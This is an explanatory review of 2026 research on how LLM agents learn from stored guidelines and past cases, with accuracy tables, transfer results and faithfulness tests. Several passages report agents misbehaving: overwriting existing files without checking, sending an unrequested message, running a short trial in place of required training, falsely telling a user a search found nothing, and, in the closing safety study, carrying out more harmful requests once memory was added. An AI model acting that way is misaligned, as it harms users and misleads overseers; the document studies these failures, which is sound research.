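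This result doesn't show that learned guidelines are reliable enough to enforce. The constraints come from the environment or the user, and the method adds rules without removing bad ones. Enforcing a bad guideline would also make it more harmful, since the model could no longer ignore it. Wu and colleagues recommend that a person check any rule before it becomes a hard constraint in high-stakes work.

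An unnecessary rule requiring the agent to open the payment record before a refund would add at most one step. A rule against refunding the full amount to a credit card would be far more dangerous, because it would block the correct refund for every customer who had paid by card alone.

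## Should the agent store specific cases or general rules?

A more general guideline applies to more inputs, but each use tends to help less. A short formula captures this trade-off. Suppose a stored item reaches the prompt for a share $c$ of inputs. If the agent's accuracy on those inputs is $a_0$ without the item and $a_1$ with it, the item changes overall accuracy by

$$c\,(a_1 - a_0)$$

The table applies the formula, with invented figures, to three rules that an agent might learn from the lamp refund.

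| Rule | Share of requests | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If a customer paid partly with a gift card, return that part to the gift card | 2% | 65% | 95% | +0.6 points |
| Find every payment method before working out a refund | 20% | 65% | 75% | +2.0 points |
| Read the complete record before acting | 50% | 65% | 60% | −2.5 points |

The narrow rule works nearly every time it applies, but the second one adds more than three times as much.

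The third rule may be useful but apply to too many requests. Suppose it raises accuracy to 75% on the same 20% of requests as the second rule, but lowers it to 50% on another 30%, perhaps because the agent reads so much that it loses track of simple requests. Average accuracy over these requests is then 60%, as in the table. Adding a condition that limits the rule to the first group would turn a loss of 2.5 points into a gain of 2.0.

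The gains from several narrow rules can also add up. Ten rules like the first one, each covering a different 2% of requests, would add 6 points in total if they didn't interfere with each other.

Jayaram and colleagues saw something similar when they tested IBM's guideline pipeline on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps. Their first version condensed the agent's lessons into 12 rules, which raised DeepSeek-V3.2's success rate from 79.8% to 82.7%. When they merged only near-duplicates, 191 guidelines remained, and the success rate rose to 89.3%. Of these, 144 came from a single lesson each, and the other 47 alone gave 85.7%, so the one-off lessons seem to have added about six tasks out of 168. That is just above the five-task difference they treat as noise, but the 11-task gap between the 12 rules and the full set is less likely to be noise.

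### One set of errors in four formats

A guideline is a rule even when it comes from a single lesson. The agent could instead store the case itself and work out what it implies. Ghaffari and colleagues' medical coding system, LearnActCoder, allows a fairly direct comparison of the two approaches.

The system has two agents, both running on GPT-5. The Coder reads a discharge summary and proposes as many plausible codes as it can. The Judge removes codes that the summary doesn't support. They go back and forth for at most three rounds.

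The memory came from the system's 1,028 mismatches with billing records. A model wrote an explanation and a reusable lesson for each one. The Coder received lessons from missed codes, such as a reminder to check for chronic conditions, and the Judge received lessons from wrong codes, such as an instruction to reject a diagnosis that the summary mentions only in passing. The system merged similar lessons and prioritized frequent ones.

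Ghaffari and colleagues also stored the same errors as raw examples and as a reflection summary. They tested every version on the same 150 new notes, with these results in per cent:

| Memory | Procedure codes: precision | Procedure codes: recall | Procedure codes: F1 | Diagnosis codes: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 14.1 | 11.5 | 41.1 |
| Raw examples | 13.0 | 14.0 | 12.1 | 42.5 |
| Reflection summary | 12.5 | 13.2 | 11.7 | 42.1 |
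| Structured lessons | 20.8 | 19.7 | 17.4 | 42.6 |

Structured lessons added 5.9 points on procedure codes (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 8.6). The F1 score rose on 65 notes, fell on 24 and stayed the same on 61. The gain of 1.5 points on diagnosis codes was not statistically significant, and raw examples did about as well as structured lessons there.

Ghaffari and colleagues didn't test whether the differences between the formats were statistically significant. Structured lessons beat raw examples by 5.3 points, almost as much as they beat no memory, so the difference is probably real. But it may not be due to the lessons being more general. The structured format also merged duplicates, put frequent errors first, and matched each lesson to one of the two agents, and no experiment isolated the effect of each feature.

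The size of the gain may also depend heavily on the sample. On a different set of 500 notes from the same hospital database, the system scored 25.8 on procedure codes without memory.

In a second dataset, which uses newer codes, the lessons mainly made the system more cautious. Across 250 notes, precision on diagnosis codes rose from 36.1% to 40.3%, while recall fell from 48.0% to 44.8%. Neither the one-point rise in F1 nor a 1.8-point gain on procedure codes was significant. A hospital worried about unsupported bills might welcome the added caution, but lower recall means more missed codes, which is a problem for an agent that keeps leaving out the blood-thinner code.

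### Similar cases or general advice

In *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory* (Hassell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), specific cases did much better than general rules. A model answered training questions, saw the right answers and wrote a critique of each of its answers. Each critique restated the right answer, explained it, and added a broader lesson for similar questions.

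Hassell and colleagues then used the critiques in two ways. For the case memory, a program retrieved the five training questions most similar to the new one, with their critiques. For the general memory, a model condensed all the critiques into one list of advice, which went into every prompt. They also tested the two memories together, and a version that retrieved five similar questions with only the right answers.

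They tested six models on seven datasets. In three of these, the model had to put a list in order according to several conditions, pick which of two papers an article cites, or judge technical medical statements. In the other four, it had to predict which of two games, books, anime titles or films a particular person had chosen. Averaging their results over the six models gives these accuracies, in per cent:

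| Task | No memory | Cases, answers only | Cases with critiques | General advice | Critiques and advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering a list | 50.3 | 48.8 | 57.9 | 58.3 | 59.4 |
| Finding the cited paper | 87.9 | 91.3 | 94.9 | 87.3 | 94.4 |
| Medical statements | 67.5 | 66.6 | 66.0 | 64.8 | 67.3 |
| Personal preferences | 53.9 | 59.7 | 63.9 | 59.2 | 64.2 |

Over all seven datasets, cases with critiques added 7.6 points, general advice 3.7, and the two together 8.1.

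The results for each task are more informative than the averages. General advice worked as well as specific cases for ordering a list, because the same procedure applies to every question. General advice did not help with finding the cited paper. One piece of advice for that task was to choose the reference most relevant to the article, which any model would try to do anyway. Neither kind of memory helped with the medical statements, probably because each statement depends on a different fact.

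The comparison is somewhat unfair to general rules. The program chose cases for each question but used the same advice for every question, and each case's critique included a general lesson. A fairer test would have included a store of separate guidelines that the program could also search.

Adding critiques to the stored cases barely helped GPT-5. Its average accuracy was 64.5% with no memory, 72.9% with general advice, 77.1% with five similar questions and their answers, and 77.4% with both the examples and critiques. A strong model can apparently work out what a few relevant examples have in common without critiques.

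Hassell and colleagues compare the case memory to nearest-neighbour methods in statistics, which look at the closest examples once the new input is known. Perhaps the best argument for storing cases is that the agent can wait until it has the new input to decide which details matter, while the writer of a guideline has to guess in advance. But using cases makes prompts longer. With GPT-4o-mini, answering questions with the case memory took more than three times as many tokens as with the general advice.

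### When the new task is a different kind of task

Cases have less to offer when nothing in the store closely resembles the new task. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Transfer Learning*, tested this with six coding benchmarks, which range from short programming puzzles to bug fixes in large projects and attempts to replicate astrophysics papers. On each benchmark, the agent could retrieve three memories, but only ones that came from other benchmarks. The success rates with GPT-5-mini, in per cent, were:

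| Memory format | What it keeps | Solved in at least one of three attempts | Solved per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 52.3 | 43.5 |
| Trajectory | Every command and its output | 53.4 | 43.8 |
| Workflow | A reusable sequence of commands | 53.8 | 44.9 |
| Summary | What the agent did and why it worked or failed | 54.6 | 45.1 |
| Insight | A general lesson without file names or similar details | 56.0 | 45.4 |

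More general formats did slightly better in both columns. On single attempts, insights beat full trajectories by 1.6 points. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, the most general insights beat the most specific ones by 1.1 points. None of these gaps is convincing alone, but they all favor the more general format.

GPT-5 classified the tasks on which insights had turned a failure into a success. Most of the benefit came from working habits, such as writing a quick test before submitting a fix. Specific algorithms accounted for only 5.5%. This makes sense because a puzzle about sorting numbers has little in common with a bug in a web framework, but testing helps with both.

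Memories from other benchmarks also caused some failures on tasks that the agent could solve without them. Kim and colleagues describe three kinds of negative transfer, meaning harm from experience gained on another task:

- Misleading resemblance. A memory looks relevant but comes from a task with a different structure, and the agent adopts its assumptions.
- False confidence. The agent runs a superficial check that a memory suggests, and stops looking for errors when its work passes.
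- Misapplied good practice. The agent follows a routine that worked before, even though it conflicts with what the new task requires.

In one case, an agent retrieved a workflow for writing an R program, applied it to a C++ project, and overwrote existing files without first checking how they were organised. General lessons can mislead an agent too. One such lesson was to check that all the necessary data and model files exist before starting an expensive experiment. The agent took this as a reason to do a short trial run instead of the full training the task required.

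Kim and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that more abstract memories transfer better. They split a memory into a part that holds in every domain and a part specific to one domain, then define its usefulness on a new task as the match with the first part minus the match with the second. A more abstract memory has more of the first part and less of the second, so it is more useful by this definition. The conclusion follows only because they treat every specific detail as noise, which means that even a memory as vague as "be careful" would count as very useful.

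In *Learning How to Remember*, Liang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested transfer between less similar tasks, using memories from ALFWorld's household chores in BabyAI, a game in which an agent moves around a grid. The success rate was 16.7% without memory, 13.5% with detailed memories and 17.7% with abstract ones. These figures fit a test of 96 tasks, in which case the agent completed three fewer tasks with detailed memories and one more with abstract ones than it did without memory. So the abstract memories were safer to transfer, but there is little evidence that they helped.

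Detailed records of past runs helped a small model, Qwen3-8B, in ALFWorld but hurt it in ScienceWorld, whose simulated school science experiments vary more. In ALFWorld rooms that the stored runs had never visited, the records raised the model's success rate from 56.3% to 72.4%. ExpeL, which combines general rules with example runs, reached the same rate. In ScienceWorld, the records lowered the model's score from 19.2 to 17.6, while ExpeL raised it to 23.1.

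### Following the right steps to the wrong goal

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *STRATA* that detailed records are both powerful and dangerous because they can give an agent steps to carry out directly. Instructions for heating tin until it melts and for cooling tin until it solidifies are close matches in a similarity search, and an agent that follows the wrong ones will do the opposite of what it should.

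Zhu and colleagues' most extreme example is Hermes, an open-source agent with a built-in memory. On ScienceWorld tasks about finding a living thing, it scored −100 with one DeepSeek-V4 model and −80 with another, although an agent without memory could solve them. They say that Hermes retrieved a procedure for the opposite goal and followed it. Across all the ScienceWorld tasks, the stronger model scored 55.8 with Hermes, 80.6 without memory, and 90.4 with ReasoningBank, which stores general strategies.

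Hermes's memory may not have caused the whole drop, because Hermes is a complete agent and Zhu and colleagues don't report its score with the memory off. Other differences between agents can also affect scores. For example, Jayaram and colleagues found that two agents without memory, both running DeepSeek-V3.2, solved 72.0% and 79.8% of the same tasks because their prompts differed.

Zhu and colleagues' system, STRATA, keeps detailed procedures but links those with opposite actions. When it retrieves one, it also shows the other, with a warning not to confuse them. This raised its score from 78.7 to 96.7 on ScienceWorld and from 89.5 to 98.6 on ALFWorld. On web tasks, where few actions have an opposite, the gain was only 1.8 points. Without the warnings, STRATA did slightly worse on ScienceWorld than an agent with no memory.

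The gains are large where they would be expected, but the ScienceWorld test had only 23 tasks, and all the experiments used models from one family. Hermes also depends on a hand-written list of only two pairs of opposites: heat and cool, and create and delete. Neither pair has an obvious connection to finding a living thing, the task on which Hermes did worst.

Sometimes only one detail of a procedure needs to change. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) follows an agent playing puzzle games whose rules it has to discover. In one game, the action that brings two markers together reverses from one level to the next. Three runs with Claude Opus 5 carried the old direction into a new level, where it was wrong. In two of them, the agent then rewrote its script to require the direction as an input each time. At the next level, it tried both directions and found the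 right one within a few actions. In the third run, the agent only corrected the stored direction, so it repeated the mistake when the controls reversed.

The lamp refund allows the same solution. "Return the gift-card amount to the gift card" keeps the exact action and leaves the amount open.

### Storing both

Many systems store both rules and cases. Each entry in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) contains a description of the case, the agent's key decisions with evidence of their effects, and guidelines, including when they do and don't apply. For household tasks, *RPMS* (2026) separately stores 64 successful action sequences, 157 lessons from failures and 12 action templates whose conditions it has confirmed.

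STRATA stores tool calls and pieces of code at the lowest of its three levels, procedures for whole tasks at the middle level, and principles that cover a group of similar procedures at the highest. Removing the highest level lowered its average score from 72.9 to 68.2. Liang and colleagues instead give the agent detailed memories when the new task closely resembles an old one and abstract memories when it doesn't. They set this rule by hand and suggest that a system could learn it.

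Storing both cases and rules does not always raise accuracy by much. In Hassell and colleagues' study, adding general advice to the cases raised accuracy by only half a point on average and made the prompts even longer.

A better reason to keep the cases is that they make the rules easier to check. As *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) points out, the original cases show the assumptions behind a rule, which matter when a new task differs from the old ones. If a rule is too broad, a model can use the cases to write a better one, but it can't recover discarded cases from the rule. Keeping the cases also protects against damage from repeated rewriting. In one shopping test in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), the original records stayed useful as the memory store grew, while workflows distilled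 from them got worse.

### When each works better

The choice depends first on how much the inputs vary. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* separates three situations: the same task or a near-duplicate, a new variant of a familiar task, and a different task with some shared structure. Cases suit near-duplicates because the old answer may need almost no changes. For different tasks, the coding and BabyAI results slightly favour general rules. Krishnan's retrieval results for familiar and new household objects suggest that new variants fall in between.

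It also matters how exact the action has to be. One of IBM's guidelines told the agent to keep requesting pages of results until a page had fewer items than the page limit. This lesson was plausible and came from many separate runs, but it didn't specify the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20 when the default was 5, so it stopped after the first page and failed a task it had previously solved. Jayaram and colleagues rewrote the guideline by hand to tell the agent to set the limit itself and continue until a page comes back empty. The new version applies just as widely but includes the detail that the agent had been guessing.

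*Remembering Is Not Enough* stores a rule only if it stays useful without the original names, values, answers and code, and it excludes formulas and query templates. This prevents an agent from copying an old solution into the wrong task. But an agent that uses the same database every day will do badly if all these details are removed, and a working query may be the most valuable thing for it to keep.

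Finally, a memory helps less when the model is already usually right on the requests it covers. In the formula, an item can add at most $c\,(1 - a_0)$. If a refund agent is already right 95% of the time on the 20% of requests that a rule covers, even a perfect rule raises overall accuracy by only one percentage point.

In IBM's tests, GLM-5 solved 87.5% of tasks both with and without its guidelines. The much weaker gpt-oss-120b rose from 39.9% to 51.2% with all 199 of its guidelines, and to 55.4% with about 29 selected ones. *LifeMem* (2026) also reports larger gains for weaker models. But a high-scoring model can still improve. GPT-5.5 went from 92.3% to 95.2% with its guidelines, a gain of about five tasks.

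Strong models probably benefit most from information they could not have learned in training, such as facts about a particular user, company or tool. They have usually already learned general advice about working carefully. In the lamp refund example, the most useful fact to store is probably that the shop's order summary leaves out gift cards, because this could matter for any refund and no model would know it in advance.

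## Do agents follow their guidelines, and how often do the guidelines mislead them?

An agent can ignore a correct guideline in its prompt, or follow a wrong one and fail a task it would otherwise have solved. The overall score doesn't show how often each happens, so researchers have looked for more direct evidence.

The simplest way to check whether a model follows its guidelines is to read its responses. Pang and colleagues did this by hand for 50 responses from Guideline Learning. With GPT-4, 94% of responses cited a guideline relevant to the input, and 98% were consistent with the guideline they cited. With GPT-3.5, the figures were 84% and 88%.

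This is weak evidence that the guidelines made a difference, because a response passes the check even if the model would have reached the same answer without them. The audit also covers only the guidelines that the model cited, so overlooking a useful guideline doesn't count against the model.

### Replacing guidelines with nonsense

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a stronger test in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*. They altered the stored text before the agent read it and measured whether the agent's success rate changed. If an agent relies on a guideline, replacing it with nonsense should make the agent succeed less often.

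They tested four systems with 13 models on nine benchmarks, which cover question answering, mathematics, household tasks and websites. Three of the systems give the agent both cases and guidelines: ExpeL, Dynamic Cheatsheet, and G-Memory, which a team of agents shares. ReasoningBank gives it only guidelines, three at a time. The changes were:

| Change | Cases | Guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | The heading stays but the runs are gone | The heading stays but the guidelines are gone |
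| Shuffle | The steps of each run are in random order | – |
| Corrupt | – | Error markers take the place of some words |
| Irrelevant | The runs come from unrelated tasks | General remarks, such as "Art expresses human creativity and emotion" |
| Filler | – | Strings of dots, asterisks and dollar signs |

Altering the example runs usually lowered the success rate much more than altering the guidelines did. With G-Memory and Qwen3-235B, agents succeeded on 78.4% of ALFWorld's household tasks. The rate fell to 47.8% when the example runs came from unrelated tasks, but stayed at 77.6% when filler replaced the guidelines. With GPT-5.2, shuffling the steps of the agents' own past runs lowered the rate from 75.4% to 47.0%, while changes to the guidelines had small and inconsistent effects. ExpeL showed the same pattern with six Qwen3 models, from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters.

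Perhaps the cases were so useful that the guidelines added nothing. ReasoningBank allows a test of this because its agent has no cases. On four groups of website tasks from the WebArena benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse when Zhao and colleagues removed the guidelines, but corrupted, irrelevant and filler guidelines worked about as well as the real ones. Gemini 3 Pro and two Qwen3 models gave similar results. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent may benefit more from superficial features, such as the presence of a block of text, than from what the text means.

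Chance could also explain part of this odd result. Two of the four groups have only 106 and 109 tasks, so a gap of five or six points between two versions could easily be noise. On 100 HotpotQA questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 53 with ExpeL's real guidelines and between 47 and 56 with altered ones. A test of this size can rule out a large effect, but it would often miss a gain of two or three points, which may be all these guidelines provide.

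The altered guidelines were also easy to dismiss. A remark about art or a row of asterisks gives an agent no instructions to follow. In the published example of corruption, most of the advice is still readable. By contrast, a run from an unrelated task contains a complete series of actions that the agent can copy. The experiment therefore doesn't show how an agent responds to a guideline that is relevant, plausible and wrong, which is the kind most likely to end up in a real guideline store.

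### Three possible reasons

Zhao and colleagues propose three reasons why guidelines have so little influence: many are vague or don't fit the task, models give more weight to other parts of the prompt, and some tasks need no guidance.

One analysis of the guidelines' content covered website tasks that an agent solved without ReasoningBank's guidelines but failed with them. The failures fell into three groups: the guidelines distracted the agent from the user's goal, the agent relied on wrong assumptions about the page, or it jumped to a conclusion without checking. Distraction accounted for 61% to 87% of the failures with two Qwen3 models, and 19% to 45% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

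In one example, an agent typed "Anker chargers" into a shop's search box but apparently never pressed Enter. The page showed unrelated products. The agent recalled a guideline about what to do when a search finds nothing, and told the user that there were no Anker chargers in the results. When run without guidelines, the agent pressed Enter and found several.

Another example is less convincing. A user asked how much money to expect back from an order cancelled in 2022. One guideline was not to open an order's details if the total was already visible, so the agent reported the visible total of an order from October 2022, which a judging model marked as a failure. Without guidelines, the agent opened a different order and reported $365.42, which the judge marked as correct. But another published example dates that order May 17, 2023, so it can't be the one cancelled in 2022.

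The three groups also add up to 100% of the failures, so there is no category for failures due to chance. But an agent that solves a task once will sometimes fail it on the next attempt, whatever is in its prompt.

For the second reason, Zhao and colleagues used gradient attribution, which estimates how strongly each part of a prompt influences a model's output. A language model has many attention heads, components that control how much each token draws on earlier ones. For head $h$ in layer $l$, the method computes

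$$\mathrm{IG}_{h,l} = A_{h,l}^{\top} \odot \left| \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{h,l}} \right|$$

Here $A_{h,l}$ is a table of how strongly each token attends to each other token. $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, which is low when the model assigns the output a high probability. The derivative measures how much the loss would change if the attention changed slightly, and $\odot$ multiplies the two tables entry by entry. Averaging the result over the tokens in one part of the prompt gives a score for that part. The full calculation takes too much memory for long prompts, so Zhao and colleagues used an approximation based on each token's embedding.

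They applied this to ExpeL with five Qwen3 models. The guidelines scored low on influence in every layer, and the example runs scored moderately. The agent's record of its current attempt scored highest, especially in the later layers.

The model may have used the guidelines even if the score is low. ExpeL puts its whole list into every prompt, so one decisive rule could have little effect on the average over all the guideline tokens. The measurement also covers only the prompt for the agent's last action, so it would miss the effect of a guideline that mattered many steps earlier, such as one about where to start looking for a kettle.

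The third reason, that the model may not need its memory, is easier to accept. On two sets of questions that require combining several facts, Qwen3-32B with ExpeL scored 62 on the first and 48 on the second. With altered guidelines it scored 63 to 65 on the first and 44 to 47 on the second, and with altered cases 63 to 65 and 43 to 47. Altering either kind of memory made little difference, probably because the model already knew enough to answer or could find what it needed.

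### When the agent asks for guidance

In a follow-up, *Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) let the agent decide when to consult its memory. While reasoning about its next action, the agent could output a special marker that made the program retrieve the relevant entries. To test whether the entries' content mattered, they sometimes returned nothing when the agent output the marker.

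The test covered two models, two memory systems and three benchmarks. Returning nothing lowered the score in all 12 combinations, by 1.3 to 8.0 points. With ReasoningBank, whose memory contains only guidelines, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's success rate on household tasks fell from 91.8% to 86.6%. This suggests that agents do use guidelines when they need help, although some of the differences must be noise. On one shopping test, Qwen3-32B's score fell by six points, but it asked for help only about four times per 100 tasks, so withholding help could have lowered the score by about four points at most.

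In 10 of the 12 combinations, the agent did worse when it was given memory at random moments than when it asked for memory and got nothing. Guidance at the wrong time may therefore be worse than none.

Some of the stronger models rarely consulted their guidelines. With ReasoningBank, Qwen3-32B consulted its memory an average of 2.17 times per household task, while GPT-5.2's average rounded to zero on all three benchmarks. If guidelines are optional, a strong model may never read them, including the few that contain facts it had no other way to get.

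### Gain, regression and the rerun test

*Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, from November 2026, separates the help that memory gives from the harm it does. Gain is the rate at which memory turns failures into successes, and regression is the rate at which it turns successes into failures. The researchers first ran the agent three times on each task without memory. Let $B_i = 1$ if it solved task $i$ in at least two of those runs, and $B_i = 0$ otherwise. They then ran it three times with memory, and $M_{i,t}$ is 1 if it solved the task in trial $t$:

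$$\text{gain} = \Pr(M_{i,t} = 1 \mid B_i = 0)$$

$$\text{regression} = \Pr(M_{i,t} = 0 \mid B_i = 1)$$

Neither number means much without a comparison, because an agent's results vary from run to run. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, and its memory has no effect. It will solve about 90 of the tasks in at least two of the three initial runs. On the next run, it will fail about 18 of those 90 and solve about 8 of the other 10, for an apparent regression of 20% and an apparent gain of 80%.

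Real agents' results vary between identical runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks. The gap between an agent's best and worst runs was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the model to always choose its most likely output didn't remove the variation. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks in an average run, but only 15.5% in every one of five attempts. More than half of its successes in a typical run were therefore on tasks it did not solve consistently.

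The memory study deals with this by running the agent three more times without memory and comparing those runs with the same $B_i$. These reruns had a regression of 9.7%, so a memory method causes extra failures on balance only if its regression is higher.

The study compared five memory methods on 821 test tasks, which covered household chores, simulated science experiments, Minecraft crafting puzzles, customer service and phone apps. The agent ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each method built its memory once from earlier runs on 38 to 54 practice tasks, and the only feedback was whether each run had succeeded. The new system, WikiTrace, writes up to three insights per run and puts all of them into the prompt. It also links each insight to the run it came from, so the agent can look up what happened. A simpler version provides the insights without the links.

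The table below shows the average scores. Its last two columns give the study's task counts, summed across its benchmarks and averaged per trial.

| Memory | Average score | Failures turned into successes (of 172) | Successes turned into failures (of 649) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5 | – | – |
| ExpeL | 80.3 | 62 | 64 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 81.6 | 61 | 53 |
| ReasoningBank | 81.7 | 66 | 53 |
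| Insights only | 87.0 | 98 | 39 |
| WikiTrace | 90.2 | 113 | 26 |

Averaged over the eight test sets, regression was 6.5% with the insights alone and 4.5% with WikiTrace, compared with 9.7% for rerunning the agent without either. The agent failed fewer of these tasks with the insights than without them, so the 6.5% is not a measure of damage done by the insights. The three older methods had about the same regression as a rerun, or more.

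The rerun test measures only the net effect of the insights. Even with a rate below 9.7%, they could have caused some new failures while preventing many more chance failures.

The links seem to help, but the reason is less certain. WikiTrace prompts the agent to open the source run when an insight lacks detail, conflicts with another insight or comes from a failure. In three of the benchmarks, the agent did this in 44% of runs on hard tasks and 22% on easy ones. However, WikiTrace also did better than the insights alone in runs where the agent never opened a source, so part of its advantage may come from instructions that make the agent more selective.

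The results were similar with a different model, GLM-5.3-flash. Across three test sets, the average score was 71.2 without memory, 90.9 with the insights alone and 92.7 with WikiTrace. Each of the three older methods did worse than no memory on at least one set.

### What caused the failures

To find out how memory does harm, the researchers took tasks that the agent had solved in all three initial runs and then failed with memory. There were 355 such failures across the five methods. A judging model, GPT-5.6-sol, compared each failed run with a successful run without memory, found the point where they diverged, and chose a cause:

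| Cause | All | ExpeL | Agent Workflow Memory | ReasoningBank | Insights only | WikiTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The item was wrong | 70 | 31 | 2 | 15 | 15 | 7 |
| The item was right but didn't cover this task | 41 | 5 | 11 | 8 | 11 | 6 |
| The agent misread or stretched the item | 45 | 11 | 13 | 13 | 2 | 6 |
| The agent passed over a better item | 28 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| No link to memory | 171 | 52 | 36 | 41 | 24 | 18 |
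| Total | 355 | 101 | 68 | 78 | 62 | 46 |

The judge traced 184 of the 355 failures, or 52%, to an item the agent had followed. The most common problem was a wrong item.

One of ExpeL's wrong rules was that the task of examining an object under a desk lamp was complete once the lamp was on and the object was next to it. The agent turned on the lamp next to a vase and declared the task done, but it failed because it also had to pick up the vase. One of the runs that the rule was drawn from contradicted it. The lamp had been on beside a pencil for several steps, but the task ended only when the agent picked up the pencil.

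Correct guidelines also caused failures. In one task, a friend had texted the user asking them to place an Amazon order and send a payment request. The agent did both, then followed a guideline about answering requests by text and sent the friend a confirmation. Nobody had asked for that message, and the benchmark counted it as an unwanted change. In a customer-service task, the agent had a correct guideline that it could change the items in an order only once. It inferred that it could change the address any number of times, and failed the task.

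ExpeL and Agent Workflow Memory both learned only from successful runs here, but ExpeL had 31 failures from wrong items and Agent Workflow Memory had 2. A likely reason is that Agent Workflow Memory stores sequences of actions that worked, while ExpeL's rules also explain why they worked. Those explanations are guesses, and a successful run provides little evidence against a wrong one.

Chance could explain some of the 171 failures with no link to memory. An agent that solves a task 90% of the time has a 73% chance of solving it three times in a row, but will still fail about one in ten later runs.

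All of these counts depend on the judge, which could attribute a failure to memory only if the agent's reasoning referred to an item, or if its actions followed the item's steps and differed from those in the successful run. This rule keeps the judge from attributing every failure to memory, but an agent can follow a guideline without mentioning it, or mention one while doing what it would have done anyway. The successful run was also a separate attempt, so the two runs might have differed by chance.

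In a related task in the same study, two models labelled why the agent opened a past run, what it was looking for, and how the run affected its next actions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.77 on the reason, 0.63 on the target and only 0.46 on the effect. Explaining a failure is most like judging an effect, so the 52% is best read as a rough estimate. Rerunning each failed task several times without the suspected item would give a better estimate.

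### Lessons from failed runs

Failed runs were the best source of insights and also the riskiest. On the crafting puzzles and science experiments, the researchers built memories from successful runs, failed runs or both. Insights from failures raised scores more than insights from successes, and using both raised them most. Allard and colleagues similarly found that failures were more useful than successes in their tests with phone apps.

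But when the agent had only the insights, regression was highest with insights drawn from failures alone, at 9.3% on crafting and 9.4% on science. When those insights came with links to the source runs, regression was 7.1% on crafting and 8.9% on science. The improvement on science is small enough to be noise.

This pattern makes sense, because a failure shows that the model is missing some knowledge, but the model has to guess the cause. In one crafting puzzle, an insight from a failed run ruled out a procedure that another insight recommended. The agent that had only the insights followed the wrong one and failed. With WikiTrace, the agent opened the successful run, found that the procedure had worked, and solved the puzzle.

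However, consulting old runs can lower an agent's success rate. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*, gave agents complete records of successful household tasks from an older version of the set-up, in which some commands had a different format. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the success rate fell from 72.4% without the records to 20.1% with them. With GPT-5.4-mini, it fell from 78.4% to 59.7%. That agent failed 38 tasks it had solved without the records, and solved only 13 that it had failed without them.

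Most of the damage came from a few outdated commands. When Li and colleagues updated them, changing 19 of 877 lines, the Qwen model's success rate rose to 82.1%. Records from the current version also raised the rate, to 79.9%. So agents do follow past cases closely, as the experiments with shuffled and irrelevant runs suggest, but this helps only while the cases are still accurate. The agents that Kim and colleagues tested on coding tasks had similar trouble with workflows from other projects.

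### Do the two main studies conflict?

Zhao and colleagues found that replacing guidelines with nonsense makes little difference, but this doesn't contradict the WikiTrace study, which traced dozens of failures to specific guidelines.

ExpeL and ReasoningBank, which seemed to ignore their guidelines, also gained little from them in the later WikiTrace study. The guidelines raised their average scores by 0.8 and 2.2 points, respectively. If the real guidelines add only a point or two, replacing them with asterisks can't lower the score by much more than that.

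An unchanged average can also hide effects in both directions. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, guidelines turn six failures into successes and six successes into failures. Replacing the guidelines with filler would leave the success rate the same, even though they changed 12 results. Zhao and colleagues define faithful use as a change in behaviour, but success rates don't show changes that cancel out. A better test would have counted the tasks that changed in each direction and compared those counts with a rerun.

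There is good evidence that models act on specific instructions, such as TRAN's rule that tweets with hashtags are offensive, or a project file's choice of package manager. General advice, such as to refine a search query, is much easier to ignore because a competent agent would do so anyway.

The effect of the insights also varied by task. More than half of the improvement from WikiTrace's insights alone came from the crafting puzzles, where the agent must learn the game's commands. On puzzles with unfamiliar target items, the insights raised the score from 56.3 to 73.0. The study didn't test filler text in place of the insights, but filler is very unlikely to have raised the score that much. On customer-service tasks, where the model already scored 86.8, the insights lowered the score to 85.1, a difference small enough to be noise.

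Newer models don't seem to explain the difference, since Zhao and colleagues got much the same results with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as with older models. Instead, guidelines probably have a strong effect when they contain something the agent needs and doesn't know, and a weak one otherwise. Someone still has to test this by giving the same agent real guidelines, filler, and plausible guidelines that are wrong.

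### Harmless lessons and harmful requests

The closest thing to such a test is a safety study by the same group, *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers let agents build up memory from harmless tasks on websites and in simulated homes, then gave them harmful requests. With memory from Agent Workflow Memory, all seven models carried out more of these requests on all three benchmarks, although nothing in the memory was harmful.

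They also tested whether the content of the memory was responsible. On one set of web requests, GPT-4o completed 37% without memory and 51% with guidelines from ReasoningBank. When they removed the guidelines and lengthened the ordinary instructions by the same amount, it completed 38%. The other four models in this test also returned to within three points of their scores without memory, so the meaning of the guidelines clearly mattered here.

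Gradient attribution supported the same conclusion. With Qwen3-32B, ReasoningBank's guidelines had a strong influence in every layer, whereas ExpeL's had scored low with the same model. The prompts were very different, since ReasoningBank supplies a few retrieved guidelines and no example runs, but the result shows that guidelines do not always score as low as ExpeL's did.

Zhao and colleagues argue that agents learn from ordinary tasks how to finish a job but never when to refuse one. Stored advice on issuing refunds might make an agent quicker to pay out on a fraudulent claim. Retrieving more entries at a time made the problem worse. Some new failures occurred because the model had become more capable rather than more compliant. In 18% to 39% of the household cases they examined, memory mainly helped the model format its output correctly, so it could carry out a request it had previously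 bungled.

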